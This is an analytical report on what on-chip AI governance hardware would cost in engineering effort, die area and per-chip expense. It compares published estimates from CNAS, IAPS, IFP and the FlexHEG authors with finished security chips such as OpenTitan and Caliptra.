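# What on-chip governance hardware would cost: engineering effort, die area and cost per AI chip

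## What is a governance block, and what kinds of cost does it bring?

On-chip governance hardware is circuitry in AI chips that checks, counts, reports or limits what those chips do, usually on behalf of someone other than the owner, such as an export-control office or the parties to a treaty. A governance block is any circuit that a designer adds to a chip for one or more of these purposes. The chips concerned are accelerators, which are specialised for AI computation and sold with their memory and packaging. Data-center graphics processors are one kind, and the usual example is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

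*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" to the American export control debate. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), officials restricted whole classes of chips because they had no reliable way to tell who held an AI chip after its export. A chip that stops working without a valid licence would allow narrower rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* also proposed later using such mechanisms to enforce international agreements on the training and deployment of AI models. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) complains that most of this writing comes from policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists, and that it rarely asks whether anyone can build the hardware, or at what cost.

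### The parts

A secure processor is a small processor, separate from the main circuits, that holds cryptographic keys and checks firmware (the low-level code that runs a chip), licences or claims about the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small component tends to have fewer hidden flaws, and that engineers have a better chance of proving its behaviour mathematically. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) uses a more capable "guarantee processor" for this job, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world and checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules.

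Counters record events such as operations performed or data moved. Accelerators already contain them for debugging, but the user can reset them. A counter for governance has to resist resetting and keep its value when the power goes off. Keeping the value is difficult because the flash memory that would hold it is slow and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that supplies enough energy for one last save when the power fails. The memory and protection around the counting circuit may therefore cost more than the circuit itself.

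A licence is a signed message that permits a chip to do a set amount of work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an on-chip circuit that checks these licences. The circuit generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. The circuit verifies the signature with a public key hardwired into the silicon, then adds to a stored allowance. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance, and when it reaches zero the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie proposes placing thousands of these circuits, called security blocks, throughout every accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them. A secure processor could instead make one check for the whole chip.

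Tamper sensors detect physical interference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists sensors for temperature, radiation, lasers and voltage disturbances, as well as a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. The mesh is usually part of a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces of an attempt to open it, which an inspector can find later. A tamper-respondent enclosure reacts immediately, for instance by erasing keys or destroying the chip, and generally needs a battery to keep its sensors working in transit and in storage. Both kinds have to let heat out, and an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

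Most of the electronics can sit on the main die (the piece of silicon that carries the accelerator's circuits), on a separate small die in the same package, called a chiplet, or on the circuit board. Signals on the main die are very hard for an attacker to reach, but only the accelerator's designer can put a block there, and only in a future generation. Another company could make a board component or a replacement network card and fit it to existing machines, but an attacker could detach it more easily. An enclosure can cover anything from a single chip to a whole rack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which each accelerator has its own enclosure and guarantee processor, or several accelerators share one of each. Sharing spreads the cost, but then one breach exposes several accelerators, and a failed chip may be stuck inside an enclosure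 that is meant to stay sealed.

Some of these parts are already on the market, so "the cost of a governance block" is ambiguous. Nvidia's data-center processors check their firmware and block a return to older versions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that firmware changes alone could enable existing chips with such features to support licensing within a year. Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest way to add on-chip measurement, but also the least secure against an attacker, since firmware can access them. A low published figure may therefore reflect either an efficient design or a small change that offers modest protection.

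### From specification to product

Nvidia and most other accelerator designers own no chip factory and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* describes the other firms involved: suppliers of design software, vendors of IP blocks (ready-made circuit designs that a chipmaker inserts into its own chip), and companies that package and test the finished dies. Adding a governance block makes work for nearly all of these firms.

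| Step | Who does it | What an added block changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Accelerator designer | Rules for licences, counts and failures; a share of the area and power budget |
| Circuit design | Designer, IP vendors | A block to write or buy, and connections to the main circuits |
| Design verification | Designer's verification engineers | Tests of the block alone and of its effect on the whole chip |
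| Physical layout | Designer, using specialised software | Space and wiring that do not slow the circuits nearby |
| Mask making | Foundry or mask supplier | Little on a die already planned; a separate set of masks for a new chiplet |
| First silicon and correction | Foundry makes the chips, designer tests them | More possible faults, and perhaps another round of manufacture |
| Volume production | Foundry, packaging and test firms | More silicon, extra parts, extra tests, keys to load |

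Masks are the patterned plates a foundry uses to project the circuit onto silicon. First silicon is the first set of chips made with them. If those chips have a serious fault, the designer corrects the layout, orders replacements for some or all of the masks and waits for the foundry to make new chips.

Petrie argues that adding security blocks would be standard procedure, because modern chips already contain many IP blocks from outside vendors. That is true of inserting a circuit, but the off-switch design also requires each block to control something the chip cannot work without. To prevent bypasses, Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every computing and data path. Verification engineers would have to show that no unlicensed work gets through and that the blocks never halt licensed work. Although a vendor can test its block in isolation, only the accelerator's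 designer can test those properties on the complete chip.

Design verification, the work of showing before manufacture that a circuit does what its specification says, already takes roughly half of project time, and most projects run late. These findings come from Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers and other project staff, 320 of them on custom-chip projects. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Only 5% of the custom-chip respondents reported that their first silicon was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' announcement of the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* put the historical level at about 30%, but Siemens changed how it recruited respondents for the 2024 survey,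 so the older figure is only loosely comparable.

Respondents named security and firmware among the causes of extra manufacturing rounds. The survey does not establish that security features lowered the success rate, and it gives no failure rate for a governance block. It does suggest that budgeting for one flawless manufacturing round is optimistic. If a faulty block can halt essential logic, a mistake in its few tens of thousands of transistors can require new masks for a die with tens of billions of transistors.

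The scale of testing has grown too. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, reported that the two companies ran tens of trillions of design cycles within days, on hardware that imitates the chip before manufacture. AI tools, however, may lower labour costs. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, most often for finding faults and writing tests, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. Staffing figures from older projects may therefore be somewhat high for a block that a company starts designing now, though the survey figures are too coarse to estimate by how much.

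### Five kinds of cost

One-time engineering cost is what a company spends to design, verify and prepare a chip for manufacture, regardless of how many it sells. For a governance block, it includes salaries, IP fees, software, masks and any extra manufacturing rounds the block causes. Estimates often give the labour in person-years, where one person-year is one person's work for a year.

The unit cost is what a maker spends to produce one more finished accelerator. Die area, measured in square millimetres, raises it because a governance block either makes the die larger, so each silicon wafer yields fewer good dies, or takes space from circuits that could have done AI work. Added parts and assembly also raise the unit cost. Examples are a chiplet, a mesh, a battery or an extra test at the packaging plant.

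Lost performance is easier to overlook because no supplier bills for it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other accelerators would take about 3% of its computing power, so a customer would pay for 100 accelerators and get the work of 97. Dedicated encryption circuits could recover much of the lost speed, but they would take up die area.

Running costs begin after the sale. Licensing needs someone to guard the signing keys, keep backups and maintain a connection to every chip. Petrie assumes a million accelerators, each with 1,000 security blocks that need two licences a day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. (Petrie's five-year total of 36 trillion licences is ten times too large for those inputs; it would be right for 10,000 blocks per accelerator.) That volume doesn't look impossible, but the price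 of the chip alone doesn't include the licensing service. Sealed enclosures also bring running costs, because operators cannot simply open them for repairs. O'Gara and colleagues add that even a low rate of false tamper alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

To add a one-time cost to a per-chip cost, you need to know how many chips will share the one-time cost. Suppose an on-die block costs $50 million to develop and $20 per accelerator to make, while a bought-in board component costs $2 million to integrate and $60 per accelerator. These figures are invented. Over 100,000 accelerators, the on-die block costs $520 per accelerator and the board component costs $80. Over 5 million, the on-die block costs $30 and the board component just over $60. The two cost the same at 1.2 million accelerators. Production volume therefore determines which design is cheaper, and a maker with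 a small product line could pay far more per chip than Nvidia for an identical block.

### Derived, elicited and guessed figures

Each figure in the following sections is labelled as derived, elicited or guessed, depending on how the published estimate was made.

A derived figure comes from a circuit, a measurement or a calculation that someone else can repeat. For example, Petrie estimates the transistor count of a security block from a published signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that gives 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. A derived figure can still be wrong if the starting circuit is unsuitable or the calculation omits something, but a reader can find the mistake.

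An elicited figure comes from asking people with relevant experience, and its value depends on who they were and what design they had in mind. Expert judgement does not always produce a number. O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They thought it plausible that the extra features would not raise the price of an already expensive chip by a large percentage, but they gave no figure.

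A guessed figure has no calculation or survey behind it, though it may come from people who know the subject well. Petrie and Aarne, for example, offer "as a rough guess" that a cost increase of 1–2% might count as a significant burden in ordinary conditions, 5% where regulation requires the hardware, and 20% where there is high-level support. These percentages are guesses about what buyers might tolerate, not estimates of what FlexHEG would cost.

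Ansari's 2026 review gives a range of 18 months to 4 years for developing on-chip governance mechanisms. CNAS published the same range in January 2024, so the two sources count as one estimate, and the repetition does not raise the figure's grade.

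## How many people and years do published estimates allow for the design?

Published estimates of the design effort use calendar time, person-years or money, which are hard to convert into one another. The range that Ansari repeats, 18 months to 4 years, is calendar time and covers only part of the work. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, is the source of that range. Their design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip and stops the chip if its firmware or licence is out of date. Current chips already have some of the necessary functions, and they expected "moderate development effort" to supply the rest. Keeping the module working while the chip's owner attacks it was the harder task. They thought leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months at best and 4 years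 at worst.

How much protection a chip needs depends on the attacker. A tamper-evident chip may be enough against someone who cheats in secret and has to avoid leaving traces, as long as inspectors visit occasionally. If the attacker is willing to cheat openly, the chip itself has to withstand the attack. CNAS proposes adding protection in stages, starting with firmware licences on chips already due for export, then tamper-evident devices, then further hardening over later chip generations until inspections matter less.

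Readers of the full CNAS report have taken different totals from it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, gives CNAS's figure for developing fully tamper-proof hardware as 4 to 8 years. Ansari gives 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Development alone could therefore take 8 years on the first reading, whereas the second includes widespread deployment in that time. The 18-month figure fits tamper-evident hardware best, since CNAS treats full tamper-proofing as a goal to work towards over several generations.

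The range doesn't determine the amount of labour, because CNAS's summary of its findings gives no headcount. To use invented team sizes, ten engineers working for 18 months would supply 15 person-years, and a hundred working for 4 years would supply 400. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* notes that the full report has no cost estimates. The summary also shows no calculation or survey behind the range, so its grade is "guessed". The guess isn't absurd for a small secure processor. According to RISC-V International, a European research consortium called HEP specified, designed and manufactured a prototype security chip within two years, though it did not have to fit the chip into an AI accelerator.

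### FlexHEG in person-years

The most detailed labour estimate is in a technical report on FlexHEG, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and published in April 2025. In it, Petrie and Aarne describe how a large outside team with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could build a working version compatible with leading accelerators. The team would put the guarantee processor in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of its cluster, so that data would have to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne divide the programme into four projects and estimate the labour for each.

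The enclosure project would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data centers, and ideally an outside team would try to defeat the result. The project has to produce something usable within one to three years, so the paper advises against unproven technology. The estimate of 2 to 10 person-years covers only tamper evidence. The paper suggests a separate project for an enclosure that could withstand a government attacking openly, and says that governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

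For the guarantee processor, they allow 2 to 4 person-years to find out whether existing network controllers could do the job, and 10 to 40 to design a new open-source IP block. The specification helps explain the wide range. The processor should be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, though they would accept less. It should store months of logs and run two copies of its own instructions in step, so that a disturbance to one copy shows up as a mismatch. Ideally, it would also have encryption hardware for a link carrying 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second. A team could avoid some of this work by starting from OpenTitan, an existing open-source design for a secure processor. The project includes manufacturing and testing the block, but the person-years don't include the foundry's bill.

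The other two projects are mostly software and mathematics. One would record what a group of accelerators computed, as a list of operations on blocks of memory and transfers between chips, and would check the list by repeating a random sample of the calculations. The language for describing these operations and the checking system would take an estimated 20 or so person-years, and tools to translate existing accelerator programs into the language would take about 4 more. The last project would develop ways to determine from these records whether a job had kept to the rules, for example whether it trained a model or how many operations contributed to an output. Basic checks would take an estimated 4 person-years, and exploring sophisticated ones would take 10 or more.

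| Work | Person-years | Labour at an assumed $300,000 per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | $0.6–3.0 million |
| Study of existing processors | 2–4 | $0.6–1.2 million |
| Guarantee processor design | 10–40 | $3.0–12.0 million |
| Workload logging | about 24 | $7.2 million |
| Automated checks | 4–14 or more | $1.2–4.2 million or more |
| All four projects | 42–92 or more | $12.6–27.6 million or more |

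The low total includes only the basic automated checks, and the high total includes both kinds of checks. The enclosure and guarantee processor projects together come to 14–54 person-years, or about $4 million to $16 million. That subtotal is the better guide for a governance block that only checks licences, because such a block does not need to log and classify workloads.

Petrie and Aarne give no cost per engineer, so the $300,000 in the table is an assumption, meant to cover salary, benefits, software and overheads. Their budget implies anywhere from about $240,000 per person-year ($10 million over 42 person-years) to almost $1.1 million ($100 million over 92). The higher rate is hard to explain as labour alone. Even at $500,000 per person-year, the four projects would cost only $21 million to $46 million. The upper part of the budget therefore has to cover other things, such as test chips,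 accelerators to experiment on and security testing, or a good deal of contingency. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting each project at a modest size, expanding the ones that need it and, if there are enough researchers, exploring alternative designs in parallel.

Petrie and Aarne give no person-years for the work that follows the four projects, which is to combine the results into one system that runs ordinary AI workloads efficiently, test its security and usability, and write standards for judging other teams' versions. They call integration with modern hardware the main uncertainty. They show no calculation for the individual project figures, so the totals are sums of guesses. The guess for the guarantee processor design matters most because it accounts for 30 of the 50 person-years between the low and high totals.

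A team of 20 people would need about two years for the low total and a little over four and a half for the high one, if it could keep everyone busy. That is close to the two to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow before deployment. Their figure assumes easy integration, through a firmware update or parts fitted to existing machines. Otherwise, the accelerator designers would have to change their chips before deployment. Petrie and Aarne give "a rough estimate" of 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs. They note that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules and that, according to some sources, a major architecture change takes three years from design to release.

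New designs also take time to displace old ones. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI on Nvidia's installed computing power, Petrie and Aarne calculate that an older generation remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Together, the two periods add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Their estimate of the displacement period assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. Slower growth would keep the old chips useful for longer.

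### A $30 million prototype

IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) proposes a smaller and more definite budget of around $30 million over three years. At $300,000 per person-year, that would pay for 100 person-years, or 33 people for the full three years, if none of it went on equipment or manufacturing. IFP's target is a mature prototype rather than a product. The prototype would work in a realistic setting, which is level 5 or 6 on the technology readiness scale that runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). Chip designers and data-center companies would then help bring the design to full maturity by working on energy use, performance and maintenance. The $30 million does not cover what those companies would spend.

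The proposed hardware is more ambitious in one respect than the version that Petrie and Aarne priced. IFP wants an enclosure that detects tampering, wipes the secret keys and disables the chip, while Petrie and Aarne ask only for evidence of tampering in their roadmap. The same $30 million would have to pay for an enclosure that is harder to build, as well as a guarantee processor, secure updates and a connection to the accelerator's data path.

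IFP suggests two ways to organise the programme. A focused research organisation, usually a non-profit company set up to solve one technical problem, would keep the money in a single team. A programme modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency, would pay several teams to try competing designs. Splitting the $30 million equally among three teams would give each $10 million, the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range. Competition reduces the risk of backing a bad design, but at this budget it could leave every team with too little money to finish a good one. IFP's essay gives no breakdown of the $30 million, so the figure's grade is "guessed".

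### Location checks for under $1 million

The smallest published estimate is less than $1 million, for location checks that chipmakers could implement purely in software, without new circuitry. CNAS reported it in a December 2024 working paper, citing *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in May 2024.

The method works because signals travel at a limited speed. A server at a known place sends a message to the accelerator, the accelerator signs a reply with a key that only it should hold, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia and chips sold to Indonesia. If the reply returns too quickly to have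 come from China, the chips are somewhere else. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chips are far away, because network congestion also causes delays.

IAPS thought that setting up such a system and running it for several years would probably cost under $1 million. CNAS repeats the figure but mentions only implementation. This omits upkeep, which matters because the method needs a network of secure servers in well-chosen places. Spread over four years, $1 million is $250,000 a year, less than the assumed cost of one engineer. The estimate is plausible if the accelerators can already sign replies and the operator rents its servers, but it leaves little money for anything else. IAPS's executive summary gives no breakdown, so this figure is also a guess.

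Some evidence suggests that the software is within reach. CNAS pointed to an early Nvidia tool for the H100 that might already provide the core function, and according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, Nvidia seems to have since added location verification as an option. It is less clear that the check can be secured against a determined owner. IAPS warns that a private fibre connection can carry signals faster than the checker expects, which makes a distant chip look closer. The owner might also extract the key from the chip and sign replies elsewhere. In the 2026 conference paper *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so this defence too is still at the research stage.

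Adding dedicated location hardware would be a different project. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a warning that methods such as mapping Wi-Fi signals carry "huge costs" in power, battery life and software, though battery life matters more for portable devices than for data-center accelerators. The under-$1 million figure does not include the cost of designing a governance block, so it would be misleading to use it as the low end of a range for that cost.

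### Why the figures are so far apart

Most of the spread comes from differences in what the money or time is supposed to buy.

| Estimate | Figure | Result | Main developer | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years | Adequate hardware security for AI chips | Leading chip firms | Tamper-evident, working towards tamper-proof |
| IAPS, May 2024 | Under $1 million | Location checks and several years' upkeep | Chip designers, in software | Whatever the chip already has |
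| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 42–92 or more person-years; $10–100 million | A working FlexHEG system | Outside team | Tamper-evident |
| IFP | About $30 million over 3 years | A prototype at readiness level 5–6 | Publicly backed research programme | Erases keys and disables the chip |

IFP explicitly distinguishes a prototype from a product and budgets only for the prototype, which has to work for its developers and a few critics. A product has to work in every accelerator a company ships, survive years of use and pass through the manufacturing steps described in the previous section. Petrie and Aarne plan for deployment, but mainly through parts that could be added to existing machines. Neither budget includes the accelerator designer's own work to put a block on the main die and verify the complete chip, which could be expensive even if the company got the finished open-source design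 for free.

The choice of developer also changes the schedule. CNAS expects chip firms to do most of the research, with outside laboratories working on separable pieces such as enclosures. To persuade the firms to add the security features, it suggests that the US government promise them continued access to some export markets in return. This incentive would require no public money. An outside team could start without the firms' agreement, but it would have to work without their confidential designs. Petrie and Aarne think that help from accelerator designers could "dramatically speed up" the project, and that even a replacement network controller would need substantial cooperation before it reached large data centers.

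MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to verify AI computation without a chip that both sides trust. Inspectors would copy traffic from the network cables and repeat parts of the computation in a separate, guarded facility. This avoids the wait for a new accelerator generation, but it requires engineering work on network equipment and physical security instead, and the chip estimates can't be used to price that work.

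The tamper-proofing requirement probably has the greatest effect on time. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* interprets CNAS's estimate for hardware development as rising from a few years to as many as eight when tamper-proofing is required. There is no comparable published figure for the added cost. Petrie and Aarne leave the hardest enclosure out of their labour estimate, and IFP includes a demanding one without pricing it separately. Adding up the published person-years therefore doesn't give the cost of a tamper-proof accelerator, because the total leaves out the part that these authors consider most difficult.

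### How the same numbers travel

Later papers make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Ansari adds no new estimate of effort, but applies the CNAS range to more work. CNAS estimated the work of securing a module on the chip, while Ansari's introduction uses the same range for a group of mechanisms that includes cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, which is a separate research problem.

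*Can Hardware Save Us from Software* takes about a year off the CNAS estimate for tamper-proof hardware to reflect progress since 2024, giving 3 to 7 years, and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centers. The author calls the one-year reduction reasonable but is "quite uncertain" about it. The essay also repeats Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2 to 4 years for deployment. It is useful for combining estimates, but it doesn't measure how long any design work took.

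The original estimates aren't fully independent either. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, the IAPS paper and the FlexHEG technical report. Fist co-wrote both CNAS papers and was a fellow at IFP when the second appeared. The IFP essay directs readers to its author's three-part series on FlexHEG, of which Petrie and Aarne's report is the second part. These people know the subject well, and a small field naturally has few authors. But the fairly close match between the $30 million budget and the 42–92 person-years is weak confirmation, because much the same group supplied both numbers.

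### What the prototype programmes produced

A few teams have built demonstrations. An article carried by CNAS (2024) describes one from November 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the startup Mithril Security used a security module in an existing chip. This kind of demonstration requires no chip design and can show that the software idea works.

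The FlexHEG group's August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set a more demanding goal. It predicted "compelling prototypes" of complete chips by the end of 2025, about 16 months later, given "a consolidated R&D effort". The plan combined a secure processor with tamper detection, a battery or other offline power source, and a way to disable the chip permanently, possibly with a small charge of nanothermite. The memo rated the components between readiness levels 2 and 6 and aimed to bring all of them to at least level 7, a prototype working in its real operating environment. IFP later allowed three years to reach level 5 or 6. The FlexHEG memo contained no budget and invited interested teams to send their own.

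According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. That is less than the later proposals call for. At the assumed $300,000 per person-year, it pays for about 13 person-years, just under the low estimate for the enclosure and guarantee processor alone. A team demonstrated an early prototype that month, but by early 2026 the technology was not ready to deploy and no FlexHEG projects were active. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* attributes this to weak incentives to adopt the hardware and the difficulty of raising large sums for something that may earn little revenue.

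On this record, the memo's goal for the end of 2025 was missed, as there was an early prototype but no sign of a complete system at level 7. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip counters for governance, including the FlexHEG version, as needing research and development, a category for ideas at level 2 or 3 that lack working prototypes. The missed date is poor evidence about the technical difficulty, because the forecast depended on a consolidated effort that never took place. It is better evidence of the risk of treating these schedules as forecasts when no one has agreed to pay for the work.

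Some related development continued outside FlexHEG. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* names two startups. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when tampered with. There is little public information on how their security compares with what CNAS described, so it is not yet clear how much, if at all, their progress shortens the estimates.

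Some of the labour figures may be more out of date than others. Logging and automated checks account for 28 to 38 of the FlexHEG person-years, and AI tools are more likely to shorten that kind of work than the wait for a foundry or the physical testing of an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which their two-to-four-year estimate allowed only if work began at once and went well. On the same estimate, a programme that started in December 2026 would deploy its first hardware between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

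## What do finished security chips show about design and verification work?

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the open designs most often mentioned as a starting point for a governance block. Both are secure processors of the kind the chip industry calls roots of trust. Their developers have published enough information to test Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10–40 person-years for a new guarantee processor. A German research chip and a commercial security chip provide further comparisons.

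### Four projects

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the team froze the hardware code in June 2023 and released the finished layout for manufacture, a step called tape-out, that November. Electronic Design's *Open for Business* puts the tape-out in mid-2023. Validated chips followed in February 2024, and the chipmaker Nuvoton began production a year later. CNX Software's *Nuvoton introduces the first security chip based on OpenTitan* (2025) reported that Chromebooks with the chip would ship in 2025. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced these Chromebooks in March 2026, more than seven years after the project began and 28 months after tape-out.

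The developers report code and contributors rather than person-years. *lowRISC*, by Drewry, Eckert and colleagues, reports more than 1.5 million lines of code shortly before the first tape-out, a third of them describing the hardware, and more than 140 contributors. Google counted over 275 contributors and 29,200 commits (saved changes to the code) by March 2026. If the 1.5 million lines had taken 40 person-years, each engineer would have written and tested about 160 lines every working day, which isn't plausible even though scripts generate some of the code.

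The 29,200 commits also allow a rough estimate of effort. At an assumed 100 to 200 commits per full-time engineer per year, they represent about 150 to 290 person-years. That seems compatible with the known staffing. lowRISC alone had 30 employees by 2023, though some of their work went to other projects. Google, Nuvoton, Western Digital, ETH Zurich and several other partners also contributed to the design.

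Caliptra is a closer match to a governance block because chipmakers build it into their own data-center chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022 (Bryankel, *Caliptra 2.1*, 2025), and version 1.0 followed in February 2024 (CHIPS Alliance, roadmap in *Caliptra*, 2025). In April 2024, Shah reported that the first chips containing it would reach the market in 2026 (*Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*). *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as in production by November 2026. The founders therefore took about four years to get from starting the project to having products, even though they reused an existing processor core. They have not published how many people worked on it.

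The German project, HEP, was much faster. Henkes, Reith and colleagues report in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* that it began in March 2021 and had taped out working chips about a year and a half later. If all fifteen people who wrote that paper had worked full-time for 18 months, they would have supplied 22.5 person-years, which is well inside Petrie and Aarne's range. But the team was building a prototype with a target speed of only 25 megahertz, and did not optimise it for speed or area. It also lacked non-volatile memory and a trustworthy random number generator, because the team found no suitable open-source versions. Licence checks and tamper-resistant counters depend on these parts.

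The commercial example is Cramium, a startup that planned a security chip on a 22-nanometre process. An engineer who advised the company wrote on the blog Bunnie Studios that the chip would cost "upwards of $20 million to tape out". At the assumed $300,000 per person-year, 40 person-years would cost $12 million, leaving $8 million for masks, software and circuit licences. Cramium's budget is therefore consistent with the top of Petrie and Aarne's range, though it covers work only up to tape-out.

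| Project | Start | First chips | Product | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | 2018 | February 2024 | March 2026 | 1.5 million lines of code; 275+ contributors |
| Caliptra | 2022 | Depends on the chipmaker | 2026 | 1.64 million gates in version 2.1 |
| HEP | March 2021 | About 18 months later | None, a prototype | 15 authors from nine institutions and companies |
| Cramium | Not published | Not published | Not published | Over $20 million to tape out |

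### How engineers verify a security circuit

Most verification happens in simulation. Engineers write a test environment that feeds the circuit inputs, often random ones within set limits, and compares its behaviour with that of a reference model. They track code coverage, the share of the hardware code that the tests have exercised, and functional coverage, the share of a planned list of situations that have occurred. OpenTitan runs more than 40,000 tests a night and has reached over 90% on both measures, for the individual blocks and for the whole chip. Verifying an open design can still require paid tools. RISC-V International noted that Caliptra's developers needed commercial simulators as well as open-source tools, because open-source tools alone couldn't run the standard industry test method it uses at the time.

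Tests with high coverage can still miss a fault that depends on an unusual sequence of events. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in a signature circuit. The algorithm generates a candidate signature and tries again if any of its numbers exceed certain limits. The circuit decided whether to accept a candidate before the last one or two numbers had arrived from memory. It passed all its standard tests, which compare outputs with known answers, and about 84,000 further checks. A later randomised run found a message for which the circuit accepted the fifth candidate when it should have continued to the eighth. The repair only required reading one or two more values in each scan.

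Formal verification avoids this dependence on test cases. Engineers write a property, such as "this register never changes after it is locked", and software searches for a sequence of inputs that would violate it. The search quickly becomes too large when a circuit is complicated, so HEP's engineers had to split their protected encryption circuit into steps and prove each one separately. Outside firms formally verify Caliptra, and the founding companies' own teams also validate the design.

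A security circuit also has to work correctly while someone is trying to disrupt it. In a fault attack, an attacker uses a voltage disturbance or a laser to flip a bit or make the processor skip an instruction. OpenTitan therefore represents "true" and "false" with long bit patterns instead of 1 and 0, and repeats important checks. *SYNFI* (2022) argued that rigorously checking such defences before manufacture is especially important for an open design, because attackers can study its code too.

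Some attacks require a physical chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how a German laboratory etched and milled OpenTitan chips to expose the die. Its researchers then fired lasers at the circuits and looked for secrets in side channels, unintended signals such as changes in power use. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures, which would benefit future tape-outs. Removing a hardware weakness found at this stage is expensive because the design has already gone to the factory.

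*An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) classified 52.9% of OpenTitan's bugs in the period studied as security bugs. Most fixes were small, changing one file and no more than 30 lines. The labour goes into finding the bug, agreeing that it matters and checking that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

### Outside review and certification

Outside review can take little effort compared with the rest of the work. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) reported in *Caliptra Security Assessment* that two consultants spent 30 person-days, about an eighth of a person-year, reviewing Caliptra's firmware. They found a serious flaw in the code that checks firmware at startup. The chip around Caliptra could interfere with a shared hashing circuit, so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but ran a malicious one. That code cannot be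 changed once the chip is made, so finding the flaw beforehand may have saved a manufacturing round. The developers had fixed all the reported problems by mid-October 2023, within about two months of the start of the review.

Kisliakov and colleagues' month-long review was too short to examine every section of code that bypassed the programming language's memory protections. They also compared adding software defences against fault attacks to "playing whack-a-mole". Bugs kept turning up in later versions. MacDonald and colleagues used a set of 34 security-relevant bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, all of which the maintainers had fixed after March 2026. Some were missing defences rather than openings for an immediate attack, but all needed investigation and repair. Verification has continued for more than two years after the first release, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists work by lowRISC,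 Google and Microsoft to extend the tests for version 2.2.

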